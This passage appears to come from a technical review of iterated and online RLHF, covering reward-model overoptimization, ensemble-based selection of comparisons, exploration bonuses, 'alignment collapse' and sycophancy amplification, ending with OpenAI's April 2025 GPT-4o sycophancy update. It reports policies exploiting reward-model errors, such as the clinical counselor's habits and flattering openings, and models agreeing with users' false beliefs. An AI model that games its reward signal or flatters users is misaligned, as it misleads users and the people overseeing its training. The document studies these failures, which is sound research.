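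Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. PPO trains the policy only on responses it generates itself. If the policy repeats one phrase in nearly every answer and generates a normal answer once in a million attempts, even a perfect reward model will rarely have a normal answer to reward. New comparisons also become less informative, because both responses in a pair have the same fault.

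This seems to conflict with *RLHF Workflow*, which continued from the latest policy without noticeably worse results. But that recipe used DPO and always measured the KL penalty from the original policy. In the interpolation runs of Wolf and colleagues, the penalty was measured from each round's starting point, so the policy could drift further every round without being penalized for the total. Their penalty was also extremely weak. Continuing from the last policy may therefore be safe if that policy has not overoptimized, which the developer has to check before the next round.

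Larger reward models also helped interpolation considerably. Policies overoptimize them less, which leaves a better policy to interpolate from. Wolf and colleagues suggest that interpolation might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, but they ran only four.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compromises between the current and original policies in the KL penalty instead of the starting weights, penalizing movement away from a mixture of the two. On three datasets, this gave higher rewards with less divergence than a penalty measured from the original policy alone. The comparison somewhat favors the method because its divergence is measured partly from the current policy, which will usually be closer to the policy being trained.

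### Why the gains flatten

In most settings, the gains became small after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round, whatever the team carried over. This fits Gao and colleagues' estimate that each additional stage helps less, although they assume that the policy continues from one stage to the next.

The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it produced gives the same reward model. A theorem about predictions that influence their own outcomes shows that repeated retraining reaches a stable model quickly under three conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks this condition, since a slight change in the scores can make a very different response the best one.

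### Larger models and later tests

The improvement in ensembles between 70 and 160 million parameters suggests that the ranking of the options could change with scale. Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size barely affected the shape of the overoptimization curve. That finding doesn't cover reward model size, which did matter here.

Many of the differences also appeared only after the policy had moved more than 50 nats of KL divergence, so a developer who stops earlier might gain little from choosing one option over another. The equivalent point in another project is hard to predict, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is unreliable for comparing the amount of optimization across methods.

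Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, tested data retention in a much simpler simulation. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network learned to predict their true quality from direct scores rather than comparisons. Each of 4,000 iterations added five new points. Training the network on only the latest 1, 50 or 500 points did not reliably stop the policy from settling on poor ones. Keeping the full history, which reached 20,000 points, brought the policy close to the best. A larger network largely solved the problem even when trained on only the latest 50 points. These results support both keeping old data and using a larger reward model, although the simulation contains no language model.

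In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained an unwanted habit into a 7-billion-parameter policy, then ran five rounds, keeping all the data and restarting the policy each time. The habit was substantially suppressed only in the fifth round, when gains in quality also slowed.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer in scale to current practice, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The policy had picked up habits such as beginning about 60% of its replies with "Okay".

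A language model identified 20 such habits during a separate training run. Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 new pairs, in which the winner scored high on the original reward model and had none of the habits, while the loser had at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the habits the policy now exploited were new.

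This was a single retraining, and psychologists did not compare the new responses. The labels came from a list of known faults, so they could correct those faults but gave the reward model little information about others. New human comparisons might have covered more of those other faults, but the experiment did not test this.

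## Choosing which responses to have labeled

Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that labeling 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, takes about four years of full-time work. A developer who labels random pairs spends part of that time on pairs whose labels the reward model already predicts well. An ensemble can help find more useful pairs because its members tend to disagree where the existing comparisons don't determine their scores.

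### Labeling the pairs that members disagree about

In their 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues sampled many pairs of video clips, had each ensemble member predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance. If a share p of the members favors the first clip, the variance of their votes is p(1 − p), a measure that *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also uses. With five members, a 3–2 split gives 0.24, a 4–1 split gives 0.16, and a unanimous vote gives zero.

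For language models, researchers usually take the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, which also reflects how confident each member is. Of the three responses used earlier to compare the combining rules, all five members score A at about 2 and C at about 3, although C is a bad answer. Three members score B at about 4, and the other two score it below 1.

| Pair | Members' probabilities that the first response wins | Variance |
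|---|---|---|
| B and A | 92%, 87%, 87%, 18%, 14% | 0.127 |
| B and C | 82%, 71%, 71%, 8%, 6% | 0.113 |
| C and A | 73% for every member | 0 |

The developer would have people compare B with A first and would never have them compare C with A, although that comparison could reveal the shared error about C.

Using probabilities avoids the problem of arbitrary zero points, since each member compares only its own two scores. The variance is also zero when every member predicts a 50% chance. This is desirable if the two responses really are equally good, because another label would add mostly noise.

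Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving counted an improvement in about three-quarters of the tasks.

### A test on human comparisons of summaries

Gleave and Irving tried the method on language models and found no benefit. They used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and hid each human label until a selection method selected that comparison. At each step, the method chose one of 16 random comparisons, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The ensemble members were full copies of one language model with 417 million parameters, each with its own random scoring layer and trained on its own random half of the data.

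Choosing the comparison with the highest variance did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random, and neither did choosing the comparison with the least certain predicted outcome. Gleave and Irving suspect that the second method wasted labels on pairs that people disagree about.

To find out why disagreement had not helped, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a simulated judge whose preference probabilities they knew. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's actual error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. They attribute this to the members' shared pretraining, which left them too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained members are more diverse.

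The test may have underestimated the benefit of selection. The method could choose only among existing pairs, and summarizing Reddit posts is a narrow enough task that random pairs may already cover it well.

In small experiments with a simulated judge, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) found that disagreement among an ensemble's members gave useful information about the ensemble's errors. The paper describes this connection as only heuristic, because the members can agree on a wrong preference, or disagree while their average prediction is right.

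Formenti and colleagues also trained two language models to write new pairs, rather than only selecting from existing ones. The first model learns to write responses that keep the ensemble's disagreement low. The second reads each response and learns to write an alternative that makes the disagreement as high as possible. On new prompts, the trained models produced more pairs on which the ensemble had high disagreement and predicted wrongly than the untrained models did.

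### Thompson sampling

Uncertain comparisons are not always useful to label. For example, a developer who wants the best answer to a question gains little from learning which of two poor answers is worse.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether it helps to concentrate on responses that might be the best. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and one of four methods chose two of them for a simulated judge to compare:

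- Passive sampling takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favors responses that a single reward model scores highly.
- Infomax takes the pair with the highest variance in the members' predicted probabilities.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and takes its favorite response, then keeps picking members until it finds one with a different favorite. After 30 failed attempts, it takes a random response instead.

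In the example with A, B and C, infomax would choose A and B. Three members have B as their favorite and two have C, so double Thompson sampling would choose B and C. It would never choose A, because A is no member's favorite. Labeling the comparison between B and C could also expose the shared error about C.

The ensemble consisted of ten small networks that read the features of Gemini Nano, whose weights did not change. To measure performance, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses and compared its pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance passive sampling reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, so the benefit did not come just from labeling better responses. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps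 because it kept requesting labels for responses already known to be poor.

For one prompt, the simulated judge preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points in training, the ensemble's average prediction favored the second response, but its confidence interval still included the correct answer. Double Thompson sampling therefore kept testing which response was better, and after 40,000 labels the ensemble favored the first. The single reward model used for Boltzmann exploration also came to favor the second response, and continued to do so.

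Several differences could explain why this experiment succeeded when Gleave and Irving's did not. The methods chose from 100 new responses per prompt instead of 16 existing comparisons, and they had up to ten times as many labels. The training loss also kept the ensemble members close to their different starting weights, which preserves diversity. Best-of-100 selection depends mainly on how well the reward model ranks the top responses, while Gleave and Irving measured accuracy across ordinary pairs. Gleave and Irving did try a version of Thompson sampling, but it was no better than random selection by that measure.

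### When the policy learns too

Gemini Nano never changed, so better labels could improve only the choice among its responses. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also updated the policy. They used language models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and a reward model served as the simulated judge.

Their method, SEA, chooses the first response by Thompson sampling. How it chooses the second depends on who provides the labels. If the labelers are users of a live product, both responses should be good, so SEA uses Thompson sampling again. If they are paid annotators, a poor response does no harm, so SEA chooses the response whose comparison with the first has the highest variance. In the example, the first response would be B 60% of the time and C 40%. With paid annotators, SEA would pair B with A, or C with B.

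SEA reached the same win rates as online DPO with random pairs using between a fifth and a half as many labels. Part of this gain came from additional training pairs that used the ensemble members' labels instead of outside ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing pairs. Double Thompson sampling gave the judge the best responses during training, but the final policy improved fastest with the mixed method for paid annotators, followed by choosing the pair with the most disagreement. One reason may be that double Thompson sampling often pairs two similarly good responses, which gives DPO a weak training signal.

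This reverses the order that Dwaracherla and colleagues found for double Thompson sampling and infomax. Labels only need to identify the best responses when the policy is fixed, but the contrast between responses also matters when the policy trains on the labeled pairs. Developers should therefore be cautious about adopting a selection method from an experiment with a fixed policy.

### Adding a bonus for exploration

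All of these methods choose among responses that the policy has already sampled, so they can rarely select the best response if the policy almost never generates it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how serious this can be. In their example, there are only two possible responses, and the starting model almost never writes the better one. Online DPO collects one comparison per round. With constant probability, its policy stays well below the best one for at least

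½ · e^(1/(8β))

rounds, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds, and for β = 0.005 it is about 36 billion. This is a worst case, but it shows that fresh samples alone don't guarantee that a policy will find good responses.

XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, adds one term to the DPO loss. The term penalizes the policy for giving high probability to responses sampled from the starting model, which leaves more probability for responses that the starting model seldom writes. In each new pair, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model. XPO needs no ensemble. Xie and colleagues prove that it can find a nearly optimal policy even when the starting model gives good responses little probability.

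Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive a similar bonus, called VPO, by changing how the reward model trains. It minimizes

preference loss − s · α · V(r)

where V(r) is the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy could achieve under reward model r, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The sign s is +1 for online training and −1 for offline training.

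Suppose two reward models fit the existing comparisons equally well, but one gives an untested response a score of 0 and the other gives it 5. With s = +1, training favors the model that gives it 5, so the policy starts writing the response and labelers get to judge it. If the response is bad, their labels will contradict that score. With s = −1, training favors the model that gives it 0, which is safer when nobody will label the response.

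Switching the sign thus follows the same rule as for ensemble scores, which is to use optimism while labelers will still check the responses and pessimism for the policy users will get.

### A flaw in the bonus formula

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* criticizes the theory behind these bonuses. It proves that rewarding a high V(r) has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. The reason is again the arbitrary zero point. As in the derivation of DPO, write the reward as

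r = β log(π/π₀) + c

where π is the best policy for r, π₀ is the starting model, and c depends only on the prompt. The KL penalty subtracts the average of β log(π/π₀), so V(r) is simply c. The reward model can therefore collect the whole bonus by adding 10 to every score, which changes neither its predictions nor the resulting policy.

Cen and colleagues had already prevented such a shift by requiring the average reward over a fixed set of responses to be zero. With that requirement, V(r) depends on the policy, and the bonus pushes the policy away from the fixed responses. The proof therefore applies only to the formula without the requirement. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the versions of XPO and VPO that researchers run in practice do encourage exploration, and it includes them as special cases of its own bonus, GEB.

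It also compares the methods over three rounds of training with a reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model, in percent.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO without a bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

These gains are small, and XPO and VPO did worse than no bonus on Llama 3. When Liu and colleagues ran XPO with continuous updates, it slightly improved the final result for their smallest model but not for the larger ones.

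GEB helped more when good responses were rare. The researchers collected 12,000 mathematics problems that the starting model had not solved in two attempts, and trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. Averaged over three benchmarks, the policy solved 56.9% of problems within 16 attempts with ordinary DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB.

These bonuses use rarity as a proxy for uncertainty, so they don't require an ensemble. But a response can also be rare because it is nonsense, and the models in an ensemble may already all give it a low score.

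### Updating after every 64 labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain so far from combining online training with an ensemble's disagreement. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. The responses were labeled by a simulated judge, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It drew each label at random according to its Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels were noisy.

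The team compared four algorithms:

1. Offline RLHF takes all its comparisons from the starting model.
2. Periodic RLHF collects new comparisons after every 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels. Each time, it retrains both models from their starting points on all the data so far.
3. Online RLHF updates the existing reward model and policy after every batch of 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the judge compares a random two.
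4. Information-directed exploration does the same, but uses an ensemble to choose the two responses.

With 200,000 labels, the last two algorithms update their models about 3,100 times, while periodic RLHF completes only seven full periods.

The ensemble is an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input that selects one of several plausible scoring functions. Setting this input to 0 selects an ordinary scoring head, which provides the reward for policy training. Settings from 1 to 100 select the ensemble members, which are used only to choose pairs of responses for labeling.

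Each member adds the outputs of two small networks that take the backbone's features as input. The first, called a prior, has random weights that never change. The second learns from the comparisons. If a member's prior scores one response 1.5 points above another, but the comparisons imply a lead of 0.4, the second network learns to contribute −1.1 to the difference. Where there are no relevant comparisons, the second network isn't trained to cancel the prior, so the 100 members' scores still differ randomly. The extra heads together add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

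The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm computes a preference probability from each of the 100 ensemble members, then sends the judge the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Labeling the highest-variance pair helps to settle the answer, rather than revealing at most a preference about wording, as the other pair would.

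This is the infomax rule that underperformed in the 2024 experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues. It may work better here because the policy improves throughout training, so fewer of the candidate responses are already known to be poor. The result also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that choosing by disagreement works well when the policy itself is learning.

### A small nudge that prevents collapse

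In earlier versions of the team's online training, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of this but gave weaker results. A small change to the training signal worked better. For a response Y compared with Y′, the signal is

p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's predicted probability and ε is a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge". A positive signal makes Y more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7, the two signals without the nudge are 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. With ε = 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so the policy gets a net push toward the responses it has sampled.

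Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not explain why. It may limit how much probability moves to responses that nobody checks. Tang and colleagues found that offline training on pairs can make both the winner and the loser less likely. When the Gemma policy writes candidates, it chooses only among the five most likely tokens at each step. Other tokens would never be sampled, so the reward model could not correct any probability that moved to them.

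The policy also learns from many pairs that the judge never labels. After each batch, it trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt, and then on responses to 64 further prompts that only the reward model scores. A regularization term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights, so its distance from the starting model has no fixed limit. Training therefore depends heavily on how quickly new labels correct the reward model.

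Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF's result at 200,000, a gain of more than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold. The tenfold figure combines the effect of choosing better pairs with the benefits of fresh responses, frequent updates and the nudge. Comparing the third and fourth algorithms isolates the ensemble's contribution better. The fourth did best in all the results discussed, but the team doesn't report how many labels the ensemble alone saved.

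### Testing the thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match a billion offline labels with one million, a thousandfold gain. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each algorithm. Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants. The win rate is 50% at n = a and approaches 100% as n grows, faster if b is larger.

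To find how many offline labels, m, would match n labels under the new algorithm, set the two win rates equal. This gives

m = a_off · (n/a_new)^(b_new/b_off)

The gain is m/n, so it grows in proportion to n^(b_new/b_off − 1). Between 20,000 labels and one million, n grows 50-fold, and the projected gain grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. The ratio of the exponents must therefore be

b_new/b_off = 1 + log(100)/log(50) ≈ 2.2

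The projection depends strongly on this ratio. The table starts from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and shows the projected gain at one million labels for other ratios.

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.2 | 1,100 |

The new algorithm's curve has to be extrapolated to five times as many labels as the experiment used, which is moderate, but the offline curve has to be extrapolated from 200,000 labels to a billion, or 5,000 times as many. Small errors in the fitted curves could therefore change the projected gain by a factor of several.

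The shape of the curve is also doubtful at that distance, because it assumes that either algorithm could reach a win rate as close to 100% as desired. The win rate here is the judge's average preference probability. If the starting model's answers to 20% of prompts are already as good as possible, a new policy can expect at most 50% on those prompts, and therefore at most 90% overall. In the 2024 experiments, the win rates of all four selection methods appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models.

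A ceiling on win rate could raise or lower the projected gain. If the new algorithm levels off soon after 200,000 labels, a million labels will match far fewer offline labels than projected. If offline RLHF levels off at a lower win rate than the new algorithm, no number of offline labels will match it, and the gain has no finite value. The thousandfold gain therefore depends mainly on the chosen curve, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured.

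Nobody is likely to test the projection directly with people, because at five minutes per comparison, a billion labels would take about 40,000 years of full-time work. A more practical test would be to run the new algorithm until it has used a million simulated labels and check whether its win rate follows the curve.

### From a simulated judge to people

In the Google DeepMind experiment, the same simulator supplied both the labels and the final win rates. If the simulator slightly favors confident answers, a policy that quickly learns this preference gets a higher win rate. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently each algorithm learns the simulator's preferences, including any that differ from people's. Since the ensemble is used to choose the responses whose labels are most informative about the simulator, it may also learn those differences sooner.

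The simulator is a reasonable stand-in for typical human choices. A similarly built one from Dwaracherla and colleagues agreed with 75.5% of the held-out human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data. But the simulator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward models assume, and human choices may not.

People may also find the selected pairs harder to judge. A simulator takes the same time to label any pair, but a person may need much longer to compare two long answers that reason differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that some selection methods produce unnatural comparisons, such as one between a very bad attempt and an irrelevant one. It therefore lists ease of answering as a separate criterion for choosing what to label. If the selected pairs take twice as long to judge, a tenfold reduction in labels reduces labeling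 time only fivefold.

Updating after every 64 labels also leaves little time to check them. Ziegler and colleagues gave up continuous collection partly because careless labels affected the reward model before anyone noticed. Larger batches would allow more checking, but many pairs would be selected before the ensemble was trained on any of their labels, and some of those pairs would be redundant.

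Christiano et al. collected labels from people, but used simulated labels to compare selection by disagreement with random selection. Dwaracherla et al., Liu et al. and Asghari et al. also used simulated judges. Of these experiments, only Gleave and Irving's compared the two selection methods on human labels, and it found no gain from using disagreement. It used a smaller ensemble than the later experiments and its policy did not learn, so it doesn't refute their results. A fair test would have people label an equal number of selected and random pairs, train a policy on each set, and have different people judge the two policies.

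A developer who adopts the method now should still have labelers compare some random pairs. Those labels can reveal errors that all the ensemble members share, and they provide a fair test set. Accuracy measured only on the pairs the ensemble disagreed about most would make the reward model look much worse than it is on the policy's ordinary responses.

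## How repeated rounds go wrong and what shows it

In iterated and online RLHF, the policy generates the responses to be labeled, however the developer selects them. The developer uses these labeled responses to retrain the reward model, then uses the reward model to train the policy that generates the next responses. When this loop works, each retraining removes the reward model's errors that the last policy exploited.

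Gauthier and colleagues describe how the loop can fail even if every label is right. They split the reward model's score into true quality plus an error. Policy training raises the total, whether the increase comes from quality or error. Suppose the reward model overrates both flattering openings and invented citations. If flattery is easier to learn, the first policy flatters. Labelers reject its responses, and retraining removes that error. But few of those responses contained invented citations, so the next policy can still exploit the reward model's error about them. The clinical counselor that Baldo and colleagues trained followed this pattern. After one retraining, most of the habits it used to exploit the reward model were new.

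Retraining the reward model can also make an existing error worse, but only if something besides the policy contributes to it. The reward model may be too small to represent what people want, so that correcting its scores for some responses distorts its scores for others. Or the labels may be biased toward the same error.

### The term that standard training drops

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its outputs determine the reward model's training data. The reward model is the follower, and its response is to be retrained on that data.

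Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that results from retraining on the policy's responses. A change in θ affects J directly, and also indirectly through φ*:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

PPO follows only the first term, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. The second, which the paper calls the parameter-steering term, measures how the policy's responses will change the reward model and how that change will affect the policy's reward.

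Restoring this term means adjusting each response's reward by how much training on that response would change the policy's future average reward. If the labels are accurate, training on an overrated response lowers its score and those of similar responses, so the adjustment is usually negative. For an underrated response, it is usually positive. Gauthier and colleagues define alignment collapse as the failure caused by dropping the term. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors, and the process never reaches the policy that would be best with the term included.

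That policy is not necessarily the one people want. The full objective is still made up of the reward model's scores, so it also favors responses that would make the reward model score the policy's other responses higher. The paper shows that, with a linear reward model, an idealized version of standard training can settle into a poor equilibrium. Outside that case, the evidence that the missing term improves alignment comes from experiments.

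### A correction for overrated responses

The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every reward-model parameter. Foresighted policy optimization (FPO), the correction that Gauthier and colleagues propose, uses a cheaper approximation. It considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model trained on direct quality scores, the corrected reward is

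r − γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where U is the response's true quality, ∇r is the gradient of its score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The squared gradient measures how easily training can change the score.

Suppose one response has a score of 5.0, a true quality of 3.0 and a squared gradient of 4. With γ = 0.1, its corrected reward is 5.0 − 0.1 · 2 · 4 = 4.2. Another response has an accurate score of 4.5, so its reward doesn't change. Standard training favors the first response, and FPO favors the second.

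A developer does not know U, so a "lookahead" version estimates the reward model's error from how its scores changed in the last retraining. If retraining lowered a response's score from 5.6 to 5.0, then 5.6 was too high, judging by the labels, and 5.0 may still be too high. The lookahead version therefore penalizes that response, and it gives a bonus to a response whose score has just risen. For reward models trained on comparisons, it uses the change in the difference between two responses' scores.

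This estimate needs recent labels on similar responses. If labelers have seen nothing like a response, retraining may hardly change its score, leaving the correction close to zero even if the response is badly overrated.

In a simple simulation, the policy chose a point in 50 dimensions, of which only three affected true quality. True quality peaked at one point, but the reward model was linear, so its score could rise without limit. Under standard training, the policy kept moving further along the 47 irrelevant dimensions, and true quality fell. With the correction, it settled close to the best point. The correction used the true quality values, which a developer would not have.

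### How well the correction worked on a language model

The language-model experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and an existing open reward model, of which only the final scoring layer was trainable. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight candidate responses to one prompt, each at most 32 tokens long, and then trained on the one with the highest reward, with or without a correction. The reward model trained on a comparison between that candidate and a reference response.

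The finished policies then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged which of two policies had answered each question more truthfully.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
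| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is the one relevant to developers, but it is weak. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each policy also came from a single training run. The lookahead estimates had the right sign for 93% of candidates, so the smaller gain may come from errors in the size of the estimates.

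The larger gain depends on what counted as a true preference. The preferences came from a frozen copy of the starting model, which rated responses higher when it assigned their words a higher probability. A correction based on those ratings pulls the policy back toward the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. Candidate selection included no KL penalty, so adding an ordinary one might have produced some of the same benefit. The reported comparisons also leave out the starting model, so they show that the correction helped but not that standard training had made the policy worse.

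The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. A reward model with only its final layer trained nearly meets this condition, but a fully trained neural network does not. In the paper's ten-dimensional simulation, the assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints tested. The approximation, which takes less compute, still pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as the more exact formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

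In that simulation, simpler options also largely prevented collapse without any correction: using a larger reward model or keeping all past data. The language-model experiment did neither, and each update of the reward model used only the newest comparisons. It therefore doesn't show whether FPO would further help a developer who already keeps every comparison.

### When the labels favor the error

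FPO corrects the reward model toward the labels, so it cannot help if the labels are biased. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias can grow. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For a policy trained to the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, their result can be written as

new odds of agreeing = old odds · m₁/m₀

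where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over the responses that correct the user.

Suppose labelers choose the agreeing response in 55% of such comparisons. This corresponds to a score difference of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 0.25 · e² = 1.85, so the trained policy agrees 65% of the time.

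Repeated rounds can compound this if each one starts from the latest policy and measures the KL penalty from there, because each round then multiplies the odds by e². If each round restarts from the original model instead, the same biased labels produce the same result each time.

| Round | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
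| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 93% |
| 3 | 65% | 99% |

Restarting therefore stops the growth but not the initial jump. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of the 0.2 more precise, and an ensemble would not help either.

A reward model can also pass a test that compares average scores and still make a policy more sycophantic. Suppose every correcting response scores 1.0, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0.8 and 5% score 1.6. Agreeing responses then average only 0.84. With β = 1, training lowers the odds of agreement by 13%. With β = 0.1, the few high scores outweigh the rest, and the odds rise about twentyfold.

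To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They instructed a model to write 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

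They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it, while an independent labeler might know better. They did not test this, but it is relevant to any developer who learns from users' reactions to their own conversations.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is β log(m₁/m₀), or 0.2 in the example with the 55% preference. This remedy requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against the detector may also learn to exploit its errors.

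### Does repeated training amplify traits by itself?

The example assumes a constant preference for agreement. Without such a preference, a trait seldom grows. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that training models on their predecessors' outputs mostly fits that description. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

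Only 12 of 270 runs met this definition of amplification when each new model learned to imitate its predecessor's documents. Amplification was also rare and hard to reproduce with chat responses. The team used new random seeds to rerun settings in which it had occurred. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original first model, but in only 1 of 170 runs where the team also retrained that model.

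DPO was the exception. Every preference pair had the latest model's response as the winner and the original model's response as the loser. When training continued from the latest model, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful financial advice grew only slightly. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. They increased only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset in each cycle, and that increase stopped after the second cycle.

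This matches the table above, since the DPO runs that continued from the latest model also measured the KL penalty from it. It also agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting the policy works best. But Roe and colleagues always labeled the newer responses as winners, so they never tested whether people would prefer them. Labelers might stop preferring them once a trait became extreme. The DPO experiments used small datasets and did not include sycophancy.

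They also had no reward model, and a reward model can carry a bias into the next round even if the policy restarts. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, extra rounds reduced an unwanted trait tied to response quality only with a loss of quality, and averaging the weights of several reward models did not stop it.

As traits were amplified, the models' writing often became visibly worse. Some of the imitating models ended up writing little but emojis. Problems were harder to detect in the DPO models because the judge still rated most of them as coherent, although their sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues therefore advise developers to track undesirable traits that human graders tend to reward, and to limit how many DPO cycles build on one another.

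### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem in a released product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

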